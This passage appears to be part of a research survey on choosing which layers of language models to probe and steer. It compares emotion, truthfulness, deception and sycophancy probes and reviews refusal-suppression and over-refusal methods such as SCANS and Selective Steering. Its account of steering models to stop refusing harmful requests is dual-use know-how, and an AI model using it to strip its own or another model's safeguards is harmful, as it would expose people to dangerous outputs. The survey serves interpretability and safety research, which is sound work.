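Later layers can also cancel a change made at an earlier one. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read short stories and rate emotions such as happiness after each sentence. Linear probes predicted these ratings well from the model's activations, but steering at layer 8 alone with a probe's weight vector did not change the ratings. Probes at other layers detected the change where the team had added it, but it vanished within a few layers. When the team steered at layers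 7 to 14 together, the effect lasted to the output.

Bigelow and colleagues attribute the fading to self-repair, in which later layers correct the altered activation, but their measurements do not establish this. Each layer's probe measures a different direction, so the added vector could remain in the residual stream without later probes detecting it. They also found that difference-in-means vectors worked at a single layer. If later layers corrected any artificial change in happiness, they should have corrected that one too.

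The direction may therefore matter as much as the layer. A trained probe gives little weight to directions in which the examples vary a lot within each class, even if the class means differ along them. Suppose the means differ by (2, 1) and the variances within each class are 4 and 0.25, with no correlation between dimensions. The best direction for separating the classes divides each difference by its variance, giving (0.5, 4). It has an AUROC of 0.94, against 0.81 for the difference in means. But the two directions are 56 degrees apart, so a push of length 1 along the better detection direction moves the activation only 0.55 towards the other class's mean.

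Sadeghi and Becker found this pattern in real models. They compared a range of directions between these two extremes, adjusting the steering strength so that each had the same side effect on unrelated text. At a layer just before the middle of each model, the best detector of truthfulness changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference in means did. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the difference in means. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept in the layer sweep, the best steering directions were closer to the difference in means than the best detecting directions were. If steering with probe weights fails, the problem may therefore be the direction rather than the layer.

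A change can also survive to the last layer and still have little effect. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, studied three speech-recognition models that make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. They moved the activations of a group with more errors towards those of a group with fewer, then counted the errors in the transcripts. Two of their experiments moved male speakers' activations towards female ones:

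| Model | Classified as female just after steering | Classified as female at the last encoder layer | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 | 8.1% → 99.9% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 36.76% → 36.88% |
| Whisper | 5.5% → 99.9% | 5.1% → 96.5% | down 0.24 points from 12.81% |

Each cell shows the number without steering, then the number with it. In Wav2Vec2, the probe could detect almost none of the change by the last layer, but that probe was inaccurate and misclassified 40% of male speakers even without steering. In Whisper, the change persisted but removed only a small fraction of the errors. Recognising words seems to depend very little on the speaker information that the probe found.

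### Emotion in three multimodal models

The largest claimed difference between reading and steering comes from *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* by Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026). They studied emotion in three models that accept text, audio and images. They trained probes to recognise emotions from audio or images and tested them on text. For steering, they added an emotion vector at one layer while the model replied to neutral prompts, and used a separate classifier to estimate how strongly the replies expressed that emotion.

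The table gives the best layers. Wang and colleagues count from 0 and divide by the highest layer number to get the depth.

| Model | Best layer for probing (depth) | Best layer for steering (depth) | Correlation between the two scores across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 |

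Three models are too few to support the team's conclusion that the best steering layer stays in a narrow band across architectures, whereas the best probing layer can be almost anywhere. If steering peaks fell at random depths, three of them would lie within 0.26 of one another about 17% of the time. The MiniCPM result is also doubtful. Steering that model towards joy at four layers had no clear effect, so its best steering layer may just be the highest point of a noisy curve.

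Comparing only the peaks also exaggerates how unrelated the two scores are. Before the experiment, the team registered that either a correlation below 0.30 or peaks at least five layers apart would count as a dissociation. All three models had peaks that far apart, but none had a correlation below 0.30. In Qwen, probe accuracy reached 95% of its maximum by layer 20, which was the best layer for steering, so choosing the earliest layer with nearly the best probe accuracy would have found it.

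### The 26-fold figure

Wang and colleagues report that steering Qwen at the right layers was about 26 times as effective as steering at the best layer for probing. The figure comes from an experiment with 30 prompts:

| Steered layers | Change in the probability of joy | 95% confidence interval | Random vector of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | 0.019 |
| 18 | 0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
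| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | 0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |

Dividing 0.549 by 0.021 gives 26, but this compares steering at four layers with steering at one. Each of the four layers received as strong a push, relative to its activation, as the single layer did, so the total intervention was larger. The team argues that location matters more than the number of layers, because moving a single push from layer 27 to layer 18 multiplies the effect by seven. However, that move adds 0.131, while going from layer 18 to all four layers adds 0.397, or three-quarters of the gap. Steering at four late layers would have been a fairer comparison.

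A ratio is also a poor summary when the smaller effect is indistinguishable from zero. Measuring each effect relative to its random control raises the ratio from 26 to more than 300, although the underlying results are the same. Even the sevenfold difference is uncertain, because the interval for layer 18 includes zero.

A second experiment, which steered one layer at a time across all 28 layers, gives better evidence. It used 100 replies for each combination of emotion, layer and strength. At the higher strength, the effect for joy peaked at layer 18 (0.194), and effects were close to zero in the last three layers. This supports the narrower claim that steering emotion works poorly in the last few layers of this model. The peaks for anger (0.079) and sadness (0.040) were much smaller, so the best layer for those emotions is less certain.

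To explain the result, the team converted each layer's activation directly into token scores, a technique called the logit lens. The word for the target emotion typically entered the 50 highest-scoring tokens at layer 23, three layers after probe accuracy had levelled off. They suggest that steering works best once the model represents the emotion clearly but before it has settled on words, and propose the formula

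steering effect at layer l ∝ max(0, p(l) − θ) × max(0, L − l − τ)

where p(l) is probe accuracy, L is the number of the last layer, and θ and τ are thresholds. The second factor is always zero at the last layer when τ is zero or more, so the formula has to predict no effect there.

The formula gives the correct peak for Qwen, layer 20, and is one layer off for Phi-4. This is weak evidence because the team fitted two thresholds separately for each model to predict a single peak. For MiniCPM, the formula gives layer 10, nine layers before the measured peak. MiniCPM had 25 layers left after the best layer for probing, so a lack of remaining computation cannot explain why the measured peaks differ.

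### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy

Bajwa and Poesio studied properties more closely related to safety and chose the detection and steering layers separately. For deception, their training data consisted of true statements written under an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. For awareness of high stakes, they used requests with and without serious consequences. For sycophancy, they used replies to a professor's claim, some agreeing with a false claim and others giving the true answer.

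The detection layer for each behaviour is the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on held-out training data. The five adjacent steering layers were chosen by normalised indirect effect, which measures the shift in the model's yes-or-no judgement of a transcript. The last column of the table gives the best probe's AUROC on a different dataset.

| Behaviour | Detection layer (AUROC when chosen) | Steering layers | AUROC on new data |
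|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 (1.000) | 11–15 | 0.992 with the same answers in honest and deceptive contexts; 0.706 on role-play |
| Awareness of high stakes | 20 (0.949) | 6–10 | 0.774 on real conversations |
| Sycophancy | 19 (0.940) | 6–10 | 0.879 on arithmetic claims |

The detection layer was nine or ten layers past the end of the steering range for high stakes and sycophancy, but inside the range for deception. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that detection works best in later layers for more complex properties. Recognising high stakes requires understanding a whole situation, and recognising sycophancy requires comparing a reply with the truth, whereas the examples in their deception data differed only in one instruction. This is plausible, but the datasets also differed in other ways. For example, the high-stakes probes typically read 58 tokens and the deception probes only six.

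For deception, the agreement between the best detection layer and the steering range depends partly on the rule used to select the detection layer. AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20. The earliest best layer fell inside the steering range, but a rule that preferred later layers could have chosen one well outside it.

The early steering ranges may also reflect the experiment's design. Bajwa and Poesio steered only the transcript's tokens, and the model gave its judgement at a later token, so the altered information had to reach that token through attention. If the model moves most of this information in its middle layers, a change at layer 20 comes too late, even if that layer represents the behaviour clearly. Steering the reply's own tokens might work best at other layers.

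The steering results were mixed. With difference-in-means vectors at twice the distance between the class means, the results on new data were as follows:

- For deception in role-play, steering closed 35% of the gap in the model's yes-or-no judgement. A judge model rated the deceptiveness of its replies at 6.71 out of 10 both with and without steering.
- For high stakes in real conversations, steering shifted the judgement by 134% of the gap, but the judge's rating rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. On prompts similar to the training data, the rating rose from 4.08 to 7.54.
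- For sycophancy, steering at this strength made the replies incoherent. A different vector, taken from a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, closed 77% of the gap but barely changed how sycophantic the replies were.

Steering at these layers evidently worked well for changing how the model judged a transcript, but mostly not for changing what it wrote. The judge rated only replies steered in the selected ranges, so the study does not show whether steering at layers 19 or 20 would have changed the replies more or less.

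### When the two layers agree

Choosing a steering layer by its probe score often reduces the steering effect moderately. The next table compares the layer with the highest AUROC to the layer with the largest steering effect in Sadeghi and Becker's sweep. The last column gives the effect at the highest-AUROC layer as a share of the largest effect.

| Concept | Model (total layers) | Highest AUROC | Largest steering effect | Share of the effect kept |
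|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B (32) | 14 | 10 | 73% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B (32) | 16 | 14 | 94% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B (48) | 24 | 21 | 68% |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B (32) | 14 | 28 | 75% |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B (32) | 18 | 28 | 77% |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B (48) | 21 | 24 | 76% |

The best layer for probing is never the best layer for steering, but steering there keeps at least two-thirds of the largest effect in every case. The distance between the two layers is a poor predictor of how much is lost. For sentiment in Llama, they are 14 layers apart and a quarter of the effect is lost, while for truthfulness in Gemma, they are three apart and almost a third is lost. The sweep has no confidence intervals for the steering effects. The true losses may also be smaller, because picking the largest of ten values slightly overstates the largest effect.

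Bourrel and colleagues found that the best layers for probing and steering a speech model can be close together or far apart. When they steered HuBERT by the speaker's age, steering at layers with more accurate probes tended to reduce errors more. The rank correlation was 0.64, and the best layers were 13 for probing and 12 for steering. When they steered Whisper by the speaker's sex, the correlation was 0.004, and the best of its 24 layers were 9 for probing and 23 for steering.

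Neither correlation is very reliable. The largest improvement in any of the 22 settings the team selected for retesting was less than 0.7 percentage points, and the improvements for speaker's sex in Whisper were about 0.2 points. With effects this small, noise could change the order of Whisper's layers and hide a real relationship. The correlation for HuBERT has a reported p-value of 0.001, but the permutation test behind it treats neighbouring layers as independent. Any two smooth curves that peak in the middle of a model would correlate strongly.

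### What carries over to refusal

The closest evidence on refusal is Foo and Lee's comparison of layers 8 and 16, in which ablation had a far larger effect at layer 16. The two layers had nearly equal AUROCs, so one could not use AUROC to find the better layer for ablation, but the result does not show that choosing by AUROC would have led to the wrong one.

The contrast between truthfulness and sentiment may be the most useful guide. Like sentiment, refusal is expressed in a few stock phrases, and steering at a late layer can make those phrases more likely. But a full refusal also requires the model to keep declining after its opening words, which probably depends on earlier computation. If so, late layers should look better when researchers score only the first token than when they judge whole replies. Arditi and colleagues exclude the last fifth of the layers as a precaution against this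 problem.

The speech results are less relevant because a speaker's sex is of little use to a speech recogniser in choosing words, whereas safety training teaches a chat model to reply differently to harmful requests. Steering along a harmfulness direction should therefore affect refusal more than steering along a speaker-sex direction affects transcription. Hase and colleagues' work on facts concerns edits to weights, so it is more relevant to choosing which layers to freeze or retrain than to choosing where to steer.

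The specific depths that worked for emotion should not be assumed to work for safety either. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, steering for emotion peaked between 0.48 and 0.74 of model depth, while Arditi and colleagues' rule chose refusal directions from depths between 0.26 and 0.78. Wang and colleagues mention a preliminary safety experiment in which layers from their band worked better than the best layer for probing, but they treat it only as a sign that the approach might transfer.

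A researcher steering refusal can still use probe scores to narrow the search for a layer. The earliest layer with nearly the highest score is a sensible place to start, and it would have been the right choice for emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni. The researcher should also test layers well before and after it, because the best steering layers were earlier for high stakes and sycophancy, and later for emotion in MiniCPM.

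## How the choice of layers changes the quality of steering

A layer can be effective for steering and still be a poor choice. A push that makes a model refuse more harmful requests may also make it write nonsense, lose knowledge or refuse harmless requests. Comparing layers therefore takes at least four measures:

- **Intended change:** how far the target behaviour moves, such as the share of harmful requests the model refuses.
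- **Fluency:** whether the text is still normal language. The usual measure is perplexity, exp(−average log-probability per token). A perplexity of 10 means that a model predicting the text is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens.
- **Retained ability:** accuracy on general tests such as MMLU.
- **Side effects:** changes in behaviour that nobody intended, such as over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

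### Matching the strength across layers

Comparisons between layers also depend on the steering strength used at each one. In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) found that activation norms in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct grow rapidly in the early layers, level off in the middle and grow sharply again near the output. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) found that prompting a model to adopt a personality trait shifts its activations more in later layers.

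Suppose that activations have a length of 20 at layer 8 and 100 at layer 28, and that the class means are 4 apart at layer 8 and 10 apart at layer 28. Three reasonable rules give quite different pushes:

| Rule | Push at layer 8 | Push at layer 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Same length everywhere | 5 (25% of the activation, 1.25 class gaps) | 5 (5%, 0.5 gaps) |
| 10% of the activation's length | 2 (10%, 0.5 gaps) | 10 (10%, 1 gap) |
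| The gap between the class means | 4 (20%, 1 gap) | 10 (10%, 1 gap) |

The first rule favours layer 8, and the second gives layer 28 the larger push on every measure except the one it holds fixed. Sadeghi and Becker used the second rule in their layer sweep, and Bajwa and Poesio used multiples of the third. A safer method is to try several strengths at every layer and compare the intended change at the same loss of output quality, for example at the same perplexity. *REAL* computes one relevance score for each layer or attention head and uses it both to select where to steer and to set the strength.

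Steering with the same strength may have different effects at different layers, because a change made at an early layer passes through more of the later layers. McKenzie and colleagues suggest this is why steering Llama-3.3-70B at 41% of its depth gave clearer results than steering at 62.5%.

### LayerNavigator and TopoSteer

Testing every layer takes many steered runs, and testing sets of layers takes far more, since 32 layers contain 4,960 different sets of three. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, avoid these runs by scoring each layer from activations they already have from computing the steering vector. They use matched pairs of examples, one with the target behaviour and one without. The score is

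S = D + C

where D, the discriminability, is a Fisher-type ratio and C, the consistency, is the average cosine between the steering vector and each pair's own difference. A layer scores highly if the two classes separate well and the pairs all differ in a similar direction.

*TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) argues that neither term measures how widely the differences are spread. Its method first rescales every coordinate at a layer to a standard deviation of 1. It then treats each pair's difference as a point and joins the points with the shortest network of straight lines between them, called a minimum spanning tree. The tree's total length is the layer's score, and the method steers at the layer where the tree is longest.

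In a two-dimensional example, suppose four pairs at layer A have the differences (2, 1), (2, −1), (4, 1) and (4, −1), whose mean is (3, 0). At layer B the mean is the same but every point lies twice as far from it, at (1, 2), (1, −2), (5, 2) and (5, −2). In each pair, the two activations lie at plus and minus half the difference. Without the rescaling step, the scores are:

| Score | Layer A | Layer B |
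|---|---|---|
| Discriminability, D | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Consistency, C | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| LayerNavigator, D + C | 1.83 | 1.38 |
| TopoSteer, tree length | 6 | 12 |
| Tree length after scaling each difference to length 1 | 0.92 | 2.16 |

LayerNavigator picks layer A and TopoSteer picks layer B. Nguyen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for D. If the class means stay fixed and every example's deviation from them grows by a factor σ, then

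D = B / (B + σ²W) and tree length = σ · L

where B and W are the scatter between and within the classes, and L is the tree length at σ = 1. Greater spread always lowers D and lengthens the tree. The rescaling step adds to the conflict, because better separation increases each coordinate's total variance and so shrinks the rescaled points. If the variance between classes equals the variance within them in every coordinate, the tree is 29% shorter than it would be with no separation.

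The theorem describes one layer whose spread changes while its standardisation stays fixed, so it shows that the two scores can disagree but not which is right. LayerNavigator seems intuitively more plausible, since a single vector should suit the examples better when their differences are similar. Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues also report in *Predictable Steering* that class separation reliably identifies the best steering layer. Their measure, d′, is the ratio called G/σ earlier. It ranks layers in the same order as D when both classes have the same spread.

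### A test on five models

Nguyen and colleagues compared the methods on five models and six tasks. Each task consists of yes-or-no questions about a trait such as conscientiousness, and they measured the probability the model gives to the answer that fits the trait. They used about 700 pairs per task to compute vectors and scores, and 100 other questions for testing. The table shows their results averaged over steering one, two and three layers at once.

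| Model | Unsteered | Random layers | D alone | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, differences scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7% | 73.1% | 76.5% | 76.8% | 78.2% | 77.2% |
| Llama-8B | 77.6% | 83.2% | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3% | 62.5% | 59.1% | 64.9% | 62.3% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2% | 85.5% | 85.8% | 85.6% | 85.9% | 85.6% |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7% | 83.0% | 82.4% | 82.8% | 83.6% | 83.5% |

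TopoSteer's main score beats LayerNavigator in seven of the 15 combinations of model and number of layers, ties in one and loses in seven, with an average advantage of 0.07 percentage points. In the paper's text, TopoSteer has 10 wins, one tie and four losses, but in the results table only the variant in the last column has that record. That variant scales every difference to length 1 before building the tree.

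This weakens the argument for TopoSteer, which is that LayerNavigator's consistency term uses only the directions of the differences, not their lengths. The more successful variant ignores lengths too. In the example above, its tree grows when the pairs' directions disagree, and that same disagreement lowers C. If the variant's success reflects anything general, it suggests that consistency is the wrong thing to reward in these tasks, not that magnitude matters.

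The evidence does not show that magnitude is useless either. The main score beats the variant in nine settings and loses in four, but its wins average only 0.7 points and its losses average 11.3. Three of the four losses are on Qwen-3B, which also accounts for 86% of the variant's total advantage over LayerNavigator. On the other four models, the average lead over LayerNavigator is 0.5 points for the variant and 0.7 for the main score.

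The choice of layers made a difference of 33 percentage points in one Qwen-3B case. For conscientiousness with three layers, LayerNavigator chose layers 21–23 and reached 51.58%, while the variant chose layers 33–35 and reached 84.86%. Layers 33–35 are at the end of a 36-layer model, where steering mostly makes particular words more or less likely. Steering there could therefore correct a general lean towards "yes" or "no" in a model that already tended to favour the right answer. The correct answers to the questions used to build the vectors are split evenly between the two words, and a model that always gave the same answer would score about 50% on such a set, close to the 51.58% that LayerNavigator reached. If this explanation is right, the gain is weak evidence about steering refusal.

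On Qwen-7B, by contrast, every method, including random choice, scored between 84.97% and 86.10% with any number of layers. Over all five models, choosing by D alone did slightly worse than choosing at random, which conflicts with Hundia and colleagues' result. LayerNavigator scored 1.4 points higher than random choice. None of these scoring rules is reliable enough to replace testing the chosen layers, and anyone proposing a new rule should compare it with random layers.

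### One layer or several

In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) used the same six traits to study how many layers to steer. The table shows average results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which gave the fitting answer a probability of 77.6% without steering.

| Layers steered | LayerNavigator | Fixed set with the largest single-layer effects | Layers predicted for each question |
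|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2% | 85.3% | 87.0% |
| 2 | 84.9% | 86.4% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 86.4% | 81.9% | about 94% |

For the middle column, the researchers used the test questions' correct answers to find the layers with the largest average effect on those questions. Even with this advantage, the result fell by more than four points when they added a third layer. Layers that work well separately can evidently work badly together, as Bajwa and Poesio also found for sycophancy.

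The total steering strength is a likely reason. In this model's most effective layers, the steering vectors point in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.65. If K vectors have equal length and every pair has cosine c, their sum is √(K + K(K − 1)c) times as long as one vector. For three layers at full strength, the sum is therefore 2.6 times as long as one vector. If each vector is divided by √K, which Nelwan and Wicaksono also tried, the sum is still 1.5 times as long. Unless the experimenter matches the total strength, any difference between steering one layer and steering three may be partly due to strength.

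Too much steering mainly damages fluency. Nelwan and Wicaksono used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of the steered models' written explanations and counted the cases where it rose by more than 100. Of the 942 cases, 97% came from steering Llama-3-8B on one trait, the desire to create allies. Steering three layers for that trait produced 30 cases, four layers produced 261 and five produced 624. The layer sets chosen by LayerNavigator caused none of these cases, but they also changed the answers least.

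Sometimes a third layer isn't needed. The researchers tested every set of three layers on each question, and one third of the best sets in Llama included one of the bottom three layers, which have almost no effect. In Aya-Expanse-8B, 61% did. When the third layer in the best set came from the effective middle band, it added seven or eight points over two layers.

In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, choosing layers one at a time brought no clear benefit over choosing them all at once. They steered one layer, collected activations again from the steered model, and recomputed the scores to choose the next layer, which might be expected to avoid layers that duplicate one another. TopoSteer's result was lower than with simultaneous selection in 8 of 10 comparisons.

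### Layers chosen for each input

The best layers can also differ between inputs. In *Where to Steer* (2026), Gadgil, Lin and Lee train a predictor that chooses one layer for each input, using tests of candidate layers on training examples as its target. Nelwan and Wicaksono extend this approach to several layers in a method called W2S-Multi, which works in four steps:

1. During preparation, steer each layer alone on training questions with known answers, and record how much each layer helps on each question.
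2. Train a small neural network to predict these effects from an embedding of the question, a vector that a separate model computes to summarise its meaning.
3. For a new question, rank the layers with this network, and use a second classifier to predict which answer steering should favour.
4. Add layers in ranked order, check the effect with a short steered run each time, and stop when another layer no longer helps or the output starts to break down.

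W2S-Multi achieved 93% of the gain from the best three layers in Llama and 65% in Aya, counting only questions where the unsteered model was not already almost certain of the fitting answer. The estimate for Aya is imprecise because only 8 to 32 such questions remained for each trait. On all test questions, Aya's average rose from about 87% to about 90% with three predicted layers, while LayerNavigator's three layers left it at about 87%. Letting W2S-Multi stop early cut the average rise in Llama's perplexity from 9.4 to 5.6 and kept nearly all of the gain.

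Choosing layers for each question may work partly by predicting the answer. If a vector pushes towards "yes" at some layers and "no" at others, a network that learns which answer fits can pick layers that push towards it. A control experiment suggests that something else also contributes, because for every trait in both models, the best layers for a question worked better on it than the best layers for another question with the same steering direction.

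Choosing layers per input requires additional training and slows steering. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison on five models, W2S-Multi averaged 81.3% and TopoSteer 78.9%, but the complete evaluation took 15.9 minutes for W2S-Multi and 8.4 for TopoSteer. W2S-Multi also had slightly higher perplexity, at 14.5 against 13.8. The variant of TopoSteer with differences of length 1, which uses fixed layers, averaged 81.5% on the same models, so choosing layers per input had no overall advantage over it.

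That comparison may understate W2S-Multi's performance. Its average for Llama-3-8B over one to three layers was 85.8% in Nguyen and colleagues' tests but about 91% in Nelwan and Wicaksono's. The two papers report very similar results for LayerNavigator and for the unsteered model, so the difference probably comes from how each team trained or ran W2S-Multi.

### Steering against over-refusal

Steering for safety also needs to vary with the input, because a model should refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. *SCANS*, by Cao, Yang and Zhao, aims to reduce over-refusal by choosing the direction of steering for each request. It computes a refusal vector at each layer, which is the difference between the mean activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless questions. It then appends the start of a compliant reply, such as "Sure", to each new request and measures how the activation changes.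 If the change resembles the average change for harmful requests, the method adds the refusal vectors, and otherwise it subtracts them.

To decide which layers to steer, Cao and colleagues divide the layers into thirds, find the main direction shared by the refusal vectors in each third, and convert it into token scores. In Llama-2-7B, the ten highest-scoring tokens for layers 10–20 include "rejected", "impossible" and "cannot". The lists for the early and late thirds contain no refusal words, so the team calls the middle layers safety-critical and steers them.

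They also tested the other thirds, and the results for Llama-2-7B only partly support this choice:

| Steered layers | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Unsafe XSTest prompts refused | Safe OKTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.76 | 58.0% | 100% | 53.7% |
| Early third | 2946 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Middle third | 9.32 | 9.2% | 93.5% | 0.3% |
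| Late third | 8.15 | 12.0% | 95.0% | 7.0% |

OKTest, like XSTest, contains harmless questions with alarming words. Steering the early layers destroyed the model's fluency. If all three groups of layers received the same multiplier, the change may have been too large for the early layers' activations, which have small norms, so some early layers may still be usable.

Steering the late layers reduced over-refusal almost as much as steering the middle layers and damaged fluency less, even though the late vectors produced no refusal words. The word lists therefore did not predict which layers would work. In Vicuna-7B, steering the middle layers preserved more refusals of harmful requests, with 99.0% refused on AdvBench compared with 93.4% for the late layers.

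The threshold for classifying a request as harmful mattered more than the choice between middle and late layers. In Llama-2-7B, lowering it from 0.75 to 0.65 raised the refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts from 9.2% to 46%. Raising it to 0.80 cut that rate to 3.6% but also cut refusals of unsafe prompts to 71%. Cao and colleagues appear to have chosen 0.75 from these same test results, so the reported balance between refusing unsafe prompts and answering safe ones may be somewhat optimistic.

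Steering greatly reduced over-refusal, but it also reduced the smaller models' general ability. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 47.2% to 40.5%, and Vicuna-7B's fell by 3.1 points. The 13-billion-parameter versions of both models lost less than one point.

### A rule for which layers to leave alone

Dang and Ngo's method, Selective Steering, aims to avoid this kind of damage by skipping layers where steering is unlikely to help. It finds a refusal direction at each layer, then uses the one most similar on average to the others for the whole model. It projects the mean activations of the harmful and harmless classes onto that direction at each layer, and steers only where the two projections have opposite signs. In Qwen2.5-7B, both projections were near zero in the early layers, had opposite signs in the middle layers and moved closer together again in the late layers.

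The rule depends on where the class averages lie relative to zero, not only on how well the classes separate. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the harmful and harmless activations had average scores of 6.4 and 1.4 and did not overlap. Both averages are positive, so the rule would skip that layer. It would accept a layer where the averages were 0.1 and −0.1 and the classes overlapped heavily. The rule makes more sense for Dang and Ngo's intervention, which rotates an activation about zero towards a chosen angle, than for adding a vector.

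Selective Steering rotates each activation without changing its length, so the growth of activations with depth matters less. Dang and Ngo compared it with an earlier rotation method that steers every layer and can change the length. They tested eight small models at rotation angles spanning the full circle. Perplexity never exceeded their limit of 2 with Selective Steering, but often did with the earlier method, especially in the smallest models. Because repetitive text can have low perplexity, they also measured repetition and how compressible the text was.

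The next table gives accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems, with each method at the angle that most suppressed refusal:

| Model | Unsteered | Earlier rotation, all layers | Selective Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 64% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88% | 0% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 81% | 94% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 70% | 0% | 69% |

The differences from 88% to 0% are too large to be noise, but this comparison changes both the set of layers and the type of rotation. Dang and Ngo report that removing either part sharply reduced performance, so both seem necessary to their method. The results above don't show how much the layer rule alone would improve ordinary steering. Directional ablation acts at every layer, yet accuracy stayed fairly high in these models, at 82% in Qwen2.5-3B and 65% in Gemma-2-2B, so skipping layers is evidently not the only way to preserve ability.

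### Side effects on other safety behaviours

General tests like MMLU can miss changes in safety behaviours that the steering doesn't target. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured these changes for five steering methods in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered to suppress refusal, reduce false statements or reduce social bias, and tested each steered model on a range of other behaviours.

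For each method, the search covered every second layer from 25% to 80% of the model's depth. For methods that add a vector, it also covered whole-number strengths from −3 to 3. The search discarded any setting that exceeded Arditi and colleagues' KL divergence limit of 0.1 on harmless prompts, then kept the one with the best validation result.

The team summarises side effects by squaring the change on each test outside the target, averaging the squares and taking the square root. A modest result can hide serious damage to one behaviour. If one of ten tests falls by 20 points and the rest do not change, the result is only 6.3.

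Reasoning hardly changed, with average side effects below 2%, so testing general ability alone would have revealed few problems. Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and trying to keep the user talking, worsened most, by up to 76%. Suppressing refusal also lowered accuracy on everyday moral questions by up to 26%, although the effect ranged from severe in Llama to negligible in Qwen.

Removing the KL limit made steering more effective at suppressing refusal and reducing false statements, but it often more than doubled the side effects. The quality of the selected layer and strength therefore depends on what the search penalises. For refusal, steering only when a prompt resembled the target kind worked better. It was as effective as steering without the KL limit, and its side effects were close to those under the limit. For bias, the check for resemblance triggered too often because the test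 prompts resembled ordinary instructions.

Siu and colleagues report results only for the combination that each search selected, so they do not show whether an earlier or later layer would have had fewer side effects. They also did not test steering towards refusal, because earlier work had found that it makes models refuse everything. Someone who wants to make a model more cautious would need to measure over-refusal separately.

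### The token position that supplies the direction

Even a careful search over layers can fail if the steering vector comes from the wrong tokens. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied the text and token positions from which they collected activations. For each variation, they searched again over the layer that supplied the vector, the layer to steer and the steering strength. They tested three models on tasks such as mentioning a given object, adopting a style and refusing. A reply counted as successful only if it showed the behaviour and remained readable.

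| Text that supplied the activations | Success, last token | Success, average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question, no reply | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Instruction, question and a reply showing the behaviour | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| The reply alone | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The average success rate varied from 19.8% to 47.6% depending on the source of the activations, even with the best layers and strength for each source. Ye and colleagues kept the highest score from each search, so the absolute rates are probably too high, but every source had the same advantage.

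They suggest that the best activations come from the point just before the model begins the behaviour, when it has processed the instruction but has not yet written anything. A further experiment supports this: in all three models, the most effective source of activations combined an instruction with worked examples and an unfinished reply that stopped just before the target behaviour. Refusal was only one of their 20 targets, but the usual method for finding refusal directions fits this pattern, since Arditi and colleagues take their vectors from the template tokens immediately before the reply.

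In the TopoSteer experiments, Nguyen and colleagues collected activations after appending "yes" or "no" to each question, so their vectors represent an answer that is already present. Collecting activations before the answer might change the results at every layer, and possibly the ranking of the selection methods.

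## Which layers' weights safety behaviour depends on

Unlike steering, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and an aligned model often refuses fewer harmful requests after it is fine-tuned on a new task. A developer who wants to prevent this needs to know which weights refusal depends on. To test a range of layers, researchers scale its weights by a constant, freeze them while the rest of the model trains, or copy them into a model without safety training.

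### How Li and colleagues located the safety layers

Li and colleagues claim that a few consecutive middle layers are crucial for recognising and refusing malicious requests. They studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-2-7b-chat, gemma-2b-it and Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct.

They first measured the angle gap between normal and malicious prompts, averaged over 500 random draws from 100 prompts of each kind. In all four models, the gap was close to zero in the first layers, widened in the middle layers and then levelled off. The starting range runs from the layer where the gap appears to the layer where it first levels off.

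The team then multiplied the weights in that range by a factor α slightly above 1, which strengthens what those layers add to the residual stream. Counting refusals of malicious requests was too coarse a measure. Scaling layers 7–12 of Llama-3 by 1.2 cut the number of malicious requests the model was inclined to answer from 29 to 9, but scaling layers 6–12 also gave 9. The team therefore counted refusals of 721 harmless prompts that contain dangerous-sounding verbs. They expected amplifying a safety-related layer to cause more mistaken refusals, and amplifying an unrelated layer to dilute the effect. They moved the upper boundary until the count peaked, then fixed it and moved the lower one.

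Llama-2 refused 169 of the 721 prompts before any scaling. With α = 1.15, the search went as follows:

| Upper boundary moves | Refusals | Lower boundary moves | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 | 187 | 8–14 | 263 |
| 9–13 | 227 | 7–14 | 268 |
| **9–14** | **237** | **6–14** | **297** |
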